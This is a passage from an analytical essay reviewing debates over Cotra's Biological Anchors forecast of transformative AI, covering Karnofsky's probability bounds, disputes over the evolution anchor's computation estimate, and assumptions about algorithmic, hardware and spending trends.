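The charge holds only if Cotra had enough freedom in choosing parameters to reach a comfortable answer, consciously or not. When OpenPhil mentions its estimate of algorithmic progress in the essay, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced exactly 30 years.

Cotra's spreadsheet could give very different dates depending on the inputs. Kokotajlo got about 2030, Hobbhahn got 2036, and the tournament forecasters' inputs gave about 2090. When Alexander tried it in 2022, he changed the weights, assumed faster progress in algorithms and slower progress in hardware, and cut the maximum spending to a tenth. These changes partly offset each other, so his median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in her rate of algorithmic progress, and she had adjusted the published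 measurements towards slower progress. She could therefore have drifted towards a respectable date, but this doesn't show that she did. Because she published the spreadsheet, anyone could see and change her assumptions.

In the 2025 thread, the respondent from the research centre said the method was a bad way to predict timelines but better than all the others. The respondent thought the hardest part to defend was the assumption that evolved designs beat human ones by about the same margin in every field, which rested on an eight-page document. The respondent suggested repeating the comparison with the technology of 1950 or 2000. If the margin varied wildly between fields, Yudkowsky would have a much stronger case that we can learn nothing about machines from the brain.

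Another person asked whether anyone should be persuaded by an argument that is a bit crazy, even if it is the best available. They reasoned that weak arguments exist for almost any date, so finding one for 2050 should hardly change a forecast. The respondent answered that Cotra's framework was better than such weak arguments and had a "medium" chance of being a good way to think about the problem, even if many details were wrong.

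Participants also disagreed about who had been closer. One commenter tried to compare the two forecasts by the date at which AI could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 report implied about 2056. Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would end the world by 2030, and in December 2022 had tweeted about whether newly conceived children would live to see kindergarten. From these half-joking statements the commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky will have done better if such AI arrives before 2037, and the commenter put the chance of that at 55%, which left him very slightly ahead.

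Yudkowsky objected that he had made no such forecast. He wrote that his answer to Cotra was that neither of them knew and that her premises were clearly false. He had called her dates too late, he said, only because people wanted to know the direction of her error. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky couldn't call people fools for believing in 2050 without implying that AI would arrive well before then. The commenter has the better argument here, because not knowing when AI will come gives no grounds for saying that Cotra's dates were too late. "I don't know" is still a defensible answer about timing, and it fits the claim that biology tells us nothing.

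## Karnofsky's defence of the report as a set of bounds

In November 2021, shortly before Yudkowsky's attack, Karnofsky published an essay for people who couldn't see why he took Cotra's report seriously. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses they had raised. He still found the report useful for judging which probabilities were reasonable for a given date, though not for picking the most likely year. He didn't think this was a new interpretation, and believed Cotra mostly agreed with it.

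### What he conceded

Cotra's calculation assumes that somebody will build transformative AI by brute force, training one enormous model by trial and error on very long tasks. Karnofsky thought this unlikely. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first and attract money, data and attention. Broader systems would then grow out of them through many design changes, and eventually some combination of systems would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without a single "master run".

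He also conceded that the calculation treats computing power as the only major obstacle. Developers have to hire researchers and run experiments too, and find a way to give a model a huge number of attempts at tasks like scientific research, which might be prohibitively difficult. A model might never learn some of these tasks by trial and error. On the other hand, an idea from neuroscience might make most of the training in Cotra's estimate unnecessary.

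Kokotajlo praised the report by comparing it to climate models, but Karnofsky used the same comparison to show what it lacked. Climate modellers try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, whereas Cotra left out factors that were already identifiable in 2021 and almost certain to matter.

### The bounds and how he reached them

| Date | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathise with |
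|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

These are limits on the probability a reasonable person might hold, and not on the date itself.

For 2060, Karnofsky relied mostly on the size of the training runs that developers could afford by then. He described a world "swimming in compute", with enough for models ten times the size of a brain to practise tasks that take a massive amount of computation to attempt even once. Developers would also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data, about as long as from the Apple IIe to his essay. By 2100, they might be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed, and they would have had more time for this work than had passed since the first programmable digital computers.

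Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 10%. The report describes plausible scenarios in which the computation is affordable by then, and it leaves out a feedback loop in which profitable AI attracts investment, which improves AI further. He also had little sympathy for anyone above 50%, because every case he had heard for 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. If long-horizon training turned out to be necessary, the computation would probably cost too much, and 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data.

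To turn these impressions into numbers, Karnofsky asked how surprised he would be if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would be "at least mildly surprised", which on most topics he would translate into a 60 to 65% probability that it would arrive by then. He lowered the figure to 50% because he thought that people who predict something so dramatic carry a significant burden of proof.

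This cuts the odds by about 40%, from roughly 5:3 to even. The same cut would lower the 18% that Cotra's model gives for 2036 to 12%, and its 78% for 2100 to 68%. Both results are close to Karnofsky's figures, although he didn't say he had calculated them this way. The cut may count the burden of proof twice, because he wrote in his reply to Yudkowsky that Cotra had already adjusted for it.

### Which direction is conservative?

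In his summary for general readers, Karnofsky had written that the report seemed more likely to put transformative AI too late than too early. He thought its treatment of long tasks was "definitely erring in a conservative direction". But he intuitively preferred conservative estimates, so his own best guesses were similar to Cotra's.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was very surprised by this use of "conservative" and would have thought it conservative to assume that AI comes soon, since that leaves less time to prepare. The reader recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord had described a conference where some AI researchers used the word to mean avoiding wild predictions, while others used it to mean being risk-averse and assuming that AI could arrive soon. Karnofsky answered that it was often reasonable to call people conservative if they hesitate to depart from conventional wisdom.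 He thought the burden of argument should fall on people who want to raise the priority of an issue.

In a reply collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky agreed with the commenter that the burden of proof reverses when deciding what to do. He said he often acted as though 10 to 15 years remained, partly because he thought his work would have the most influence in that case. It's consistent to forecast late and prepare early, but someone who saw only "50% by 2060" would not have known that Karnofsky had already lowered the number on general principle.

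### Whether affordable computation limits the date

Enough computation by 2060 makes transformative AI likely by then only if the training would work and developers have solved everything else. Cotra's model also gives a lower chance of enough computation by 2060 than Karnofsky's essay suggests. Her curve crosses 50% in 2052 and reaches only 78% in 2100, so it must be around 55% in 2060, which leaves about a 45% chance that the computation would still be too expensive. Karnofsky's unadjusted 60 to 65% is therefore higher than the model's figure, even before anyone subtracts something for missing data or failed experiments. To justify his estimate, he needed a fair chance that somebody would find a cheaper route.

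His argument for 2100 relies less on extra assumptions. If nobody found a route needing less computation, his two-in-three estimate would require an 86% chance that developers had dealt with the other obstacles by the time they could afford the computation. That is high but not absurd for a period of 80 years. The claim about repeating evolution's computation was also less certain than it sounded, since Karnofsky noted in another comment that the evolution anchor implies only about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

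Karnofsky's main answer to the other obstacles was that several decades is a very long time. He expected researchers to concentrate on training data once computation was plentiful and data was the bottleneck. The internet would keep growing, companies could design products that collect the right information, and AI systems might learn by competing with one another, much as people do. This argument makes the late limit plausible, but it rests on a general view of how research responds to money. Someone who thinks current methods are missing a fundamental idea has little reason to accept it.

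The early limit has even less to do with biology. An estimate of the computation one method needs can show that developers won't be able to afford that method by 2036, but it can't show that they won't find a cheaper one. If the model's 18% is right and there are no other obstacles, a forecaster would need to give a cheaper method a 39% chance in the remaining cases to reach 50% by 2036. Karnofsky thought a completely different approach was possible but saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. That was a reasonable opinion in 2021, but Cotra's calculation provided no evidence for it.

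When a commenter asked what the report was supposed to achieve, Karnofsky replied that it had lengthened his own timelines, because he learned from it that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. He guessed that it might have shortened other people's. Finding that an argument for an early date is weaker than it seemed is a good reason to be less confident in that date, but it isn't evidence for a late one.

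### Did readers treat it as a forecast anyway?

Most reviewers, including Alexander on Astral Codex Ten and Yudkowsky, treated the report as a best-guess forecast rather than a set of bounds. They had some reason to. About three months before his essay on bounds, Karnofsky had published a summary calling Cotra's approach the best available "best guess estimate" method, and Cotra had adopted the report's median as her own.

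Karnofsky also left out the nuance in a brief email to the economist Tyler Cowen, where he wrote that people could run the analysis in many ways and that all of them pointed to transformative AI this century. Matthew Barnett objected that the median of the conservative version was right at 2100, so the statement was true only "by the slimmest of margins". (Cotra had given about 2090 as the latest median she found plausible.) In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky called Barnett's response thoughtful but stood by nearly all of his own statement, and attributed most of the disagreement to the email's brevity.

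### Grilo and Holm's check of the numbers

Grilo and Holm also treated the probabilities as forecasts in their June 2022 critique of Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, which they wrote for a training programme in finding flaws in influential work. *AI Timelines* gives the same three figures as the bounding essay, but without the ranges. It cites nine in-depth pieces, six of them by Open Philanthropy. Grilo and Holm compared Karnofsky's figures with the three pieces that gave numerical forecasts.

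They fitted two types of curve to each forecast, using only its probabilities for 2036 and 2100, then combined the three forecasts in four ways.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060, as stated | By 2060, on the fitted curves | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Over 10% | 50% | Not fitted | 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 49% | 41–42% | 69% |
| Cotra | 18% | Over 50% | 40–41% | 80% |
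| Davidson, from limited information | 8% | 13% | 11–12% | 18% |
| The three combined | 8–19% | None | 27–41% | 74–80% |

Every fitted figure for 2060 is below Karnofsky's 50%, but Grilo and Holm judged his forecast reasonable. They noted that the curves were less accurate far from 2036 and 2100, and that the survey and Cotra's report themselves gave about 50% or more. This is fair, since the curve fitted to Cotra's forecast gives 40% by 2060 even though her median is about 2050. But it also means their curves couldn't test the figure Karnofsky spends most effort on in his essay.

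Their weights also affect the result. They gave more weight to forecasts with narrower fitted curves, so Cotra's received 65%, the survey 30% and Davidson's 5%. One of the four combined results is identical to Cotra's fitted curve. Karnofsky had based his figures largely on Cotra's report, so it isn't surprising that his figures agreed with a mixture made mostly of her forecast. A plain average of the three stated forecasts gives a little under 40% by 2060 and 56% by 2100. Both are lower than Karnofsky's probabilities but well inside his ranges.

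Grilo and Holm asked Karnofsky to explain how he derived his numbers from his sources and to define transformative AI more clearly. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, while Cotra's definition was about economic growth and the survey asked about machines that outperform workers at every task. Grilo and Holm did not analyse the other six pieces or check whether further surveys and forecasts would change the result. They also wondered whether Karnofsky had missed research in Chinese.

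They also considered whether publishing such forecasts might speed up a race to build AI. They thought Karnofsky's forecasts were more likely to make people expect AI later, because the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2055 when his article appeared and 2040 by May 2022.

### The bounds in late 2026

Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 has since moved outside the range he gave. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he quoted the three bounds as the best public record of what he had believed in 2021 and for several years before. He wrote that he was now above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". He thought that whether the old numbers were bad forecasting depended on how foreseeable the change had been. He said that few people had contradicted him with comparably specific forecasts that now looked more correct, but he credited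 Kokotajlo with being closer in an earlier exchange.

Some people had been above his 50% limit for years. In the same thread, Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, drew their probabilities for when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Six had medians of 2035 or earlier, so they gave at least even odds by 2036. The limit was therefore too low to describe what informed people could believe, even if most of their reasons had nothing to do with Cotra's report.

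The 10% minimum has held up much better. In her 2022 update, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%. A reader later inferred from her comments that she saw a 50% chance of reaching a milestone well short of transformative AI by 2031 or 2032.

The range for 2060 now looks too low at both ends. Karnofsky hasn't published a new figure for that year, but someone who gives even odds by 2031 would have to expect a very long stall in progress to stay below 75% by 2060. Barnett still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and put his own at around 2045. His median implies more than 50% by 2060 but less than 50% by 2036, which would keep him within Karnofsky's limit for 2036. For 2100, the lower limit of one in three is now hard to reconcile with any of these forecasts, though the upper limit of 90% is still a matter of judgement.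 Another participant in the thread pointed out that transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score any of the dates yet.

Karnofsky defended the decisions he had based on the bounds more firmly than he defended the numbers. He had thought a 10 to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, and who puts much less work into a full forecast of its price. He recalled that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for technical alignment research and less effort on policy. He thought following their advice would often have led to worse decisions, even though their timelines now looked better than his.

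## The dispute over the evolution anchor

Karnofsky's argument about 2100 relied partly on the claim that developers might by then be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Cotra estimated that total at 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and had spent less time on it than on any other anchor. Some readers who doubted the rest of the report still found it appealing. They could question whether a brain-sized network would be enough, but evolution had already produced intelligence.

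### Counting the worms

Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The evolution anchor uses three estimates. The first is the time since animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years. The second is the number of nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms, alive at any moment, which is between 10²⁰ and 10²². The third is the computation each worm performs, which Cotra assumed to be around 10,000 FLOP per second. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses.

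One human brain does as much computation as 100 billion nematode worms, but the worms outnumber people by more than 100 billion to one. All nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, compared with 7 × 10²⁴ for all humans. There were no people for nearly all of the 600 million years of evolution that the anchor covers, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode.

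Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that Cotra had treated all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error. That isn't quite right, since by her own figures humans now do almost as much computation as nematodes. She used nematodes as a stand-in for early ancestors, but they are a rough one, because her count of 10²¹ covers a whole phylum, far more animals than any single ancestral species would have had, and leaves out every other kind of small animal.

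Alexander also gave the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The figure in Cotra's report is 10⁴¹, and Epoch AI gives the same number in its summary. The forecaster Ege Erdil arrived at 10⁴⁵ by a different method, so Alexander may have mixed up the two figures.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose, reports that the evolution anchor alone reaches a 50% chance only around 2090. By then Cotra's assumed improvements in algorithms and chip prices have hit their limits, and affordable compute grows only with the economy, at about 3% a year. At that rate each order of magnitude takes 78 years, so raising the requirement by four orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, would move the date to about 2400.

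Cotra thought engineers could do better than natural selection. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its habitat can support, not on saving computation. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, whereas a programmer could test directly for the behaviour they want. She still left the median at 10⁴¹, partly for simplicity and partly because she might have undercounted, since simulating the smallest ancestors' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Lowering the estimate by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which assumes a more efficient way of training, and she called leaving it alone "an easy fudge".

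### The world the animals lived in

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepted the count of neurons but thought the anchor left out the environment. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a programmer who reran evolution would have to simulate the animal's surroundings too. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needs a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a realistic planet with an atmosphere might need far more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

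Elsewhere in her report, Cotra had discussed the computation needed to supply a model's training data or environment. She noted that text, code and images take almost none, and that in the video games of the time, the game engine and the AI player used roughly similar amounts. She thought it likely, though not certain, that running the model would continue to take more computation than supplying its data or environment. Sempere found this too tentative to support an upper bound.

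A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated how much computation simulating the environment would add. Cotra's animals use 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so another 4 × 10²⁴ for their environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is enough to give every 10 m × 10 m square a high-end graphics card. It is also enough to give each of ten billion human-sized creatures near-photorealistic surroundings. Giving every nematode a graphics card would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP, but the commenter didn't think nematodes mattered that much, and guessed that a cleverer simulation could reduce the computation by around six orders of magnitude.

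Sempere replied that the squares would have to interact at their edges, and that so many interacting parts might be hard to run in parallel. Rohin Shah added that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came from machine learning, and that there was no reason to expect the compute needed to simulate worlds to fall at the same pace. If it fell more slowly, the anchor's date could move later even if its 2020 estimate were right.

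During a 2023 mentorship programme, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt worked on *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which tries to quantify Sempere's concern. They calculated that running Minecraft's hardware for the whole period would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an existing atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible beside 10⁴¹, but they cover only one game world or one atmosphere shared by every animal on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt then spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up when they realised that a simplified world would reflect their own guesses about what might be enough, not what evolution had needed, which defeats the purpose of using evolution as an anchor.

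Some readers replied to Sempere that 10⁴¹ was only a soft upper bound, but this doesn't help if the complaint is that the bound is too low. The better reply is that engineers can save at least as much computation as simulating the environment adds. The commenter's figures make this plausible but don't establish it.

The blogger meanderingmoose wanted to count much more than the environment. The blogger argued that counting the brain's computation makes sense for a single lifetime, because that is where the learning happens. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's neurons matter only because they affect whether it reproduces, as its heart and gut do. The post therefore counts atoms. It assumes 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second over evolutionary history. The post gives the total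 as 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt noticed that the figures multiply to 10⁶⁰. A bound that high gives a forecaster almost no information. The blogger didn't expect developers ever to reach it, because they can study working brains instead of starting from molecules.

### Counting energy instead

Erdil's 10⁴⁵ avoids the question of which parts of nature to simulate. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the energy flowing through the Earth limits how much computation can happen on it. Ahuja and Schmidt give the steps. The Earth's budget of 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year could pay for about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space. Erdil then subtracted:

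- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than that;
- two or three because one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures;
- four or five because real systems are much less efficient than the theoretical minimum;
- two or three because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution.

This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this bound by using the efficiency of a human brain, or of a whole human body, in place of the physical limit. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight powers less computation than a joule used inside a person. Their upper bounds were 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ for the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

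These bounds look too low for the method described. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The figure of 6 × 10⁴⁰ is about three million times smaller, presumably because it excludes energy that never reached a nervous system, and it is only as reliable as that adjustment. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as an unpolished draft and warned that the approach "might be fundamentally flawed".

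| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | Energy, at human efficiency | 2 × 10³⁷ to 9 × 10³⁷ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | Energy, at human efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |
| Erdil | Energy, at a discounted physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Forum commenter's extreme case | A graphics card for every nematode | 10⁴⁸ |
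| meanderingmoose, corrected | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

These are all estimates of how much computation evolution used, which may be very different from how much developers need. By Ahuja and Schmidt's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about as much computation as Cotra's ancestral population performed in two seconds. GPT-4 should have the abilities of a very primitive worm if machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection.

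A commenter replying to Erdil thought that this kind of failure ruled the anchor out completely and undermined the whole report. Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, answered that nobody was using the anchor as a central estimate. He also didn't think a decade in which training compute grew by six or seven orders of magnitude was strong evidence against a requirement near 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Developers of language models have reached some abilities with far less compute than evolution used, but this doesn't establish that they can do the same for every ability a transformative system needs.

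### Whether evolution got lucky

Erdil's main worry was about anthropic selection, which means that people can only observe a history that led to people. If life evolves on a vast number of planets and almost none of them produce intelligence, the inhabitants of a lucky planet would add up their own history and conclude that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough. But a rerun with the same amount of computation would almost certainly fail. The observed amount would have to be divided by the chance of success, and observers can learn very little about that chance from a single success they were bound to see.

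One reply was that picking the best of many parallel attempts is much less useful than running one attempt for longer, so a million failed planets don't make the task a million times harder. Erdil agreed, but pointed out that in an infinite universe the number of failed planets might have no limit. He then found a way to estimate the correction, using the economist Robin Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise. In this model evolution has to get through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With N such steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of success by 2ᴺ. Hanson's figures imply roughly one success per 10²⁰ planets, so to make success likely on a single planet, the time must grow by

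20 ÷ N orders of magnitude

Erdil assumed ten hard steps, which adds two orders of magnitude and gives 10⁴³ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt took Hanson's estimate to be about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, which would add about two to seven orders of magnitude. A single hard step would add 20.

Hanson's model also suggests when the luck happened. On a planet where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, hundreds of millions of years apart. Apes became humans within a few million years, so that change probably wasn't a hard step. If most of what matters for general intelligence appeared then, Erdil's correction might be unnecessary. But Cotra's calculation starts with the first neurons, so a rerun of evolution would still have to get from something like a jellyfish to something like an ape, which took long enough to include a hard step or two.

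Octopuses are some evidence that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Their last common ancestor with humans lived over 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses separately evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. A trait that requires extraordinary luck is unlikely to evolve twice on one planet. The evolution anchor therefore probably needs only a modest correction for luck, though this reasoning doesn't extend to abilities that only humans have.

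### How much the forecast depends on it

The median hardly depends on the evolution anchor. Alexander found on Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Cotra put 35% on the three anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon one, and another 35% on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that every anchor is too low. The median of the combined distribution is therefore close to the median of the medium-horizon anchor. The evolution anchor is already far above that point, so raising it to 10⁴⁵ or even 10⁶⁰ FLOP leaves the combined median almost unchanged. Lowering it to Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses also has little effect, since those are close to the long-horizon anchor's median.

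Probabilities for the end of the century change somewhat more. The anchor has a 10% weight and about even odds of being affordable by 2100. If the cost of simulating a world made the anchor unaffordable, Cotra's 78% probability by 2100 would fall to about 73%. Sempere suggested a change of about 0.1% for people who tracked their timelines carefully and didn't much care about this anchor. He suggested about 10% for those who greatly preferred Cotra's estimate to Carlsmith's or Davidson's and now moved all her weight on the anchor to much later dates. Anyone who had relied mainly on the evolution anchor might change their view by much more. Shah said the objection barely affected his timelines.

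The anchor has a bigger influence through the other weights. Cotra gave a 90% probability that evolution's computation or less would be enough, and the other weights are all shares of that 90%. Someone who accepts Sempere's or Erdil's objection, or Lin's about search spaces, might lower the 90%, and with it every probability for this century. But Cotra also had a defence that doesn't depend on estimating the number of worms. She noted that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any in 2020, on far more data than existing trends called for, and she doubted that even experts could be confident such a model would fail.

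The LessWrong user who thought the nematodes cast doubt on Cotra's other estimates reasoned that the computation inside individual worms obviously had no bearing on how humans evolved. The cancellation is only weak evidence that the model is sound, because it follows from weights that the same analyst chose. But no other anchor uses the worm count, so an error in it can't affect the others.

The lifetime, genome and neural network anchors all use the estimate of the human brain's computation, so an error in that estimate can affect all three. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the published estimates Carlsmith collected run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, a range of almost ten orders of magnitude.

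## The dispute over algorithmic progress, hardware and spending

Cotra's date depends on trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending, as well as on the brain estimate. Critics wrote far less about these trends than about the anchors. But when better data arrived, her largest measurable error turned out to be in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She had told readers that, of the model's main parts, she had "spent the least time" on this one.

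### What Cotra assumed

Cotra's main source on algorithms was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Across the six, the computation required halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months for 21 years. Cotra knew of one older study, which covered six fields, but hadn't examined it in detail. Paul Christiano told her it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

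Cotra thought these rates were probably too fast for transformative AI. Researchers can directly improve their score on a simple benchmark, but they couldn't do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She therefore assumed slower progress and limited how far each anchor's computation requirement could fall by 2100. She allowed smaller reductions for anchors that already required little computation.

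| Anchor | Years for the requirement to halve | Largest fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Short horizon | 3 | 2 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 |
| Medium horizon | 2 | 3 |
| Long horizon | 2 | 4 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 |

Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years. It had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018. She chose a figure between the two partly because the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of technology. She also expected a one-off sixfold gain from chips specialised for deep learning, and thought optical computing or something unforeseen might follow. In passages that Hadshar collected from the report, Cotra says she had interviewed no hardware experts and read no industry forecasts. She thought these numbers were the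 "most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the document.

Her spending forecast relied on what technology companies could afford. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 required the cost of the largest run to double every six months, which she thought was in line with recent growth. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she guessed that such a company could borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for a project that might produce transformative AI. Since a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, she expected a run of about $100 billion to be possible by 2040. She based her ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

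### Barnett's case for a wider and later forecast

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett mainly objected that Cotra had entered each trend as a single number. Her distribution over training compute was very wide, but she treated the rate at which developers would approach it as known. Her final curve therefore left out a large part of her uncertainty.

Barnett also thought computation would get cheaper more slowly than Cotra assumed. Another group had found that prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and supercomputer progress had also slowed. Barnett attributed most of the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. He gave a 20% chance that the trend would speed up over the next 20 years and keep that pace for another 30. He concluded that a corrected forecast would cover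 a wider range of dates and predict AI later, and that the report gave him little reason to change his earlier view that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

A commenter pointed out that a wider distribution also makes AI by 2030 more likely, because it thickens the early tail as well as the late one. At Cotra's rates, the medium-horizon median is 21 years away. If the true yearly gain is one and a half times what she assumed, the wait falls to 14 years, and if it is two-thirds of what she assumed, the wait rises to 32. The late side stretches further, as Barnett said, but Open Philanthropy cared most about the early side, where his criticism implied more urgency.

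Other commenters argued about the economics of chip factories. One noted that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A factory that opened in 2020 had cost $17 billion, and if both trends continued, by around 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output. If computation became cheaper because of increasingly expensive factories, the doubling time for computation per dollar would have to lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20. Another commenter answered that each new factory also produces far more, so manufacturers could build smaller ones when they can no longer afford the largest. The first replied that economies of scale are enormous in this industry and that manufacturers cannot build one-fiftieth of a factory.

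A third group questioned whether general price trends were relevant. Developers could buy specialised chips, use less precise arithmetic and connect chips more efficiently, so the price of computation for AI might fall faster than the price of computation in general. This objection has held up well. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. She had originally used a chip that was about to be replaced by one two to three times better, ignored the two- or threefold discount that big companies get, and assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's capacity when they were reaching about half. Together these account for almost exactly the difference. Her starting figure was about one order of magnitude too low, equivalent to a little under three years of progress at the rates she assumed. Her rate of improvement looks reasonable so far. Epoch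 AI's later figures include a gain of about 35% a year, which halves the price every 2.3 years.

Barnett thought that if hardware progress slowed, one should be similarly conservative about anything that depended on it, possibly including algorithmic progress. In a later exchange with Karnofsky, he agreed that slower hardware progress would increase the pressure to innovate, but said it would also leave researchers with less computation for testing their ideas. The argument is good, but the slowdown hasn't happened, and applying the argument to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have moved it in the wrong direction.

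### nostalgebraist on Moore's law

The essay *On bio anchors*, which nostalgebraist had published by early September 2022, went further. As Alexander summarised it on Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist saw the whole model as amounting to the assumption that Moore's law continues indefinitely. On this view, if computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually have enough even for an absurd method such as rerunning evolution, so the biological detail adds little.

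Alexander said he never entirely understood this objection, since the model also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth and is still useful for calculating a date from its assumptions. But an assumption deserves more scrutiny when the result depends heavily on its exact value, as Cotra's long-range results did on hardware. She allowed computation per dollar to rise by 6.4 orders of magnitude after 2025. By 2100, spending could add about 3.3 orders of magnitude, and algorithms could add three for the medium-horizon anchor.

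If hardware prices had stopped falling in 2025, spending and algorithms together would have supplied about 6.3 of the 7.9 orders of magnitude that the medium-horizon median required, leaving that median out of reach for the rest of the century. With hardware progress but no algorithmic progress, developers would have reached it in the mid-2060s. In Cotra's model, nostalgebraist was therefore right that hardware mattered most for the far future. The objection is weaker for the next decade or two, when spending was supposed to grow fastest.

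In passing, nostalgebraist also warned readers about the algorithmic forecast, since it rested on one paper about image classifiers. He praised Cotra for saying how little time she had spent on it but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Alexander later called nostalgebraist "spiritually correct". Progress has not yet depended on whether Moore's law lasts, and the algorithmic forecast turned out to be the more important example.

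### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. According to Hadshar, the tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

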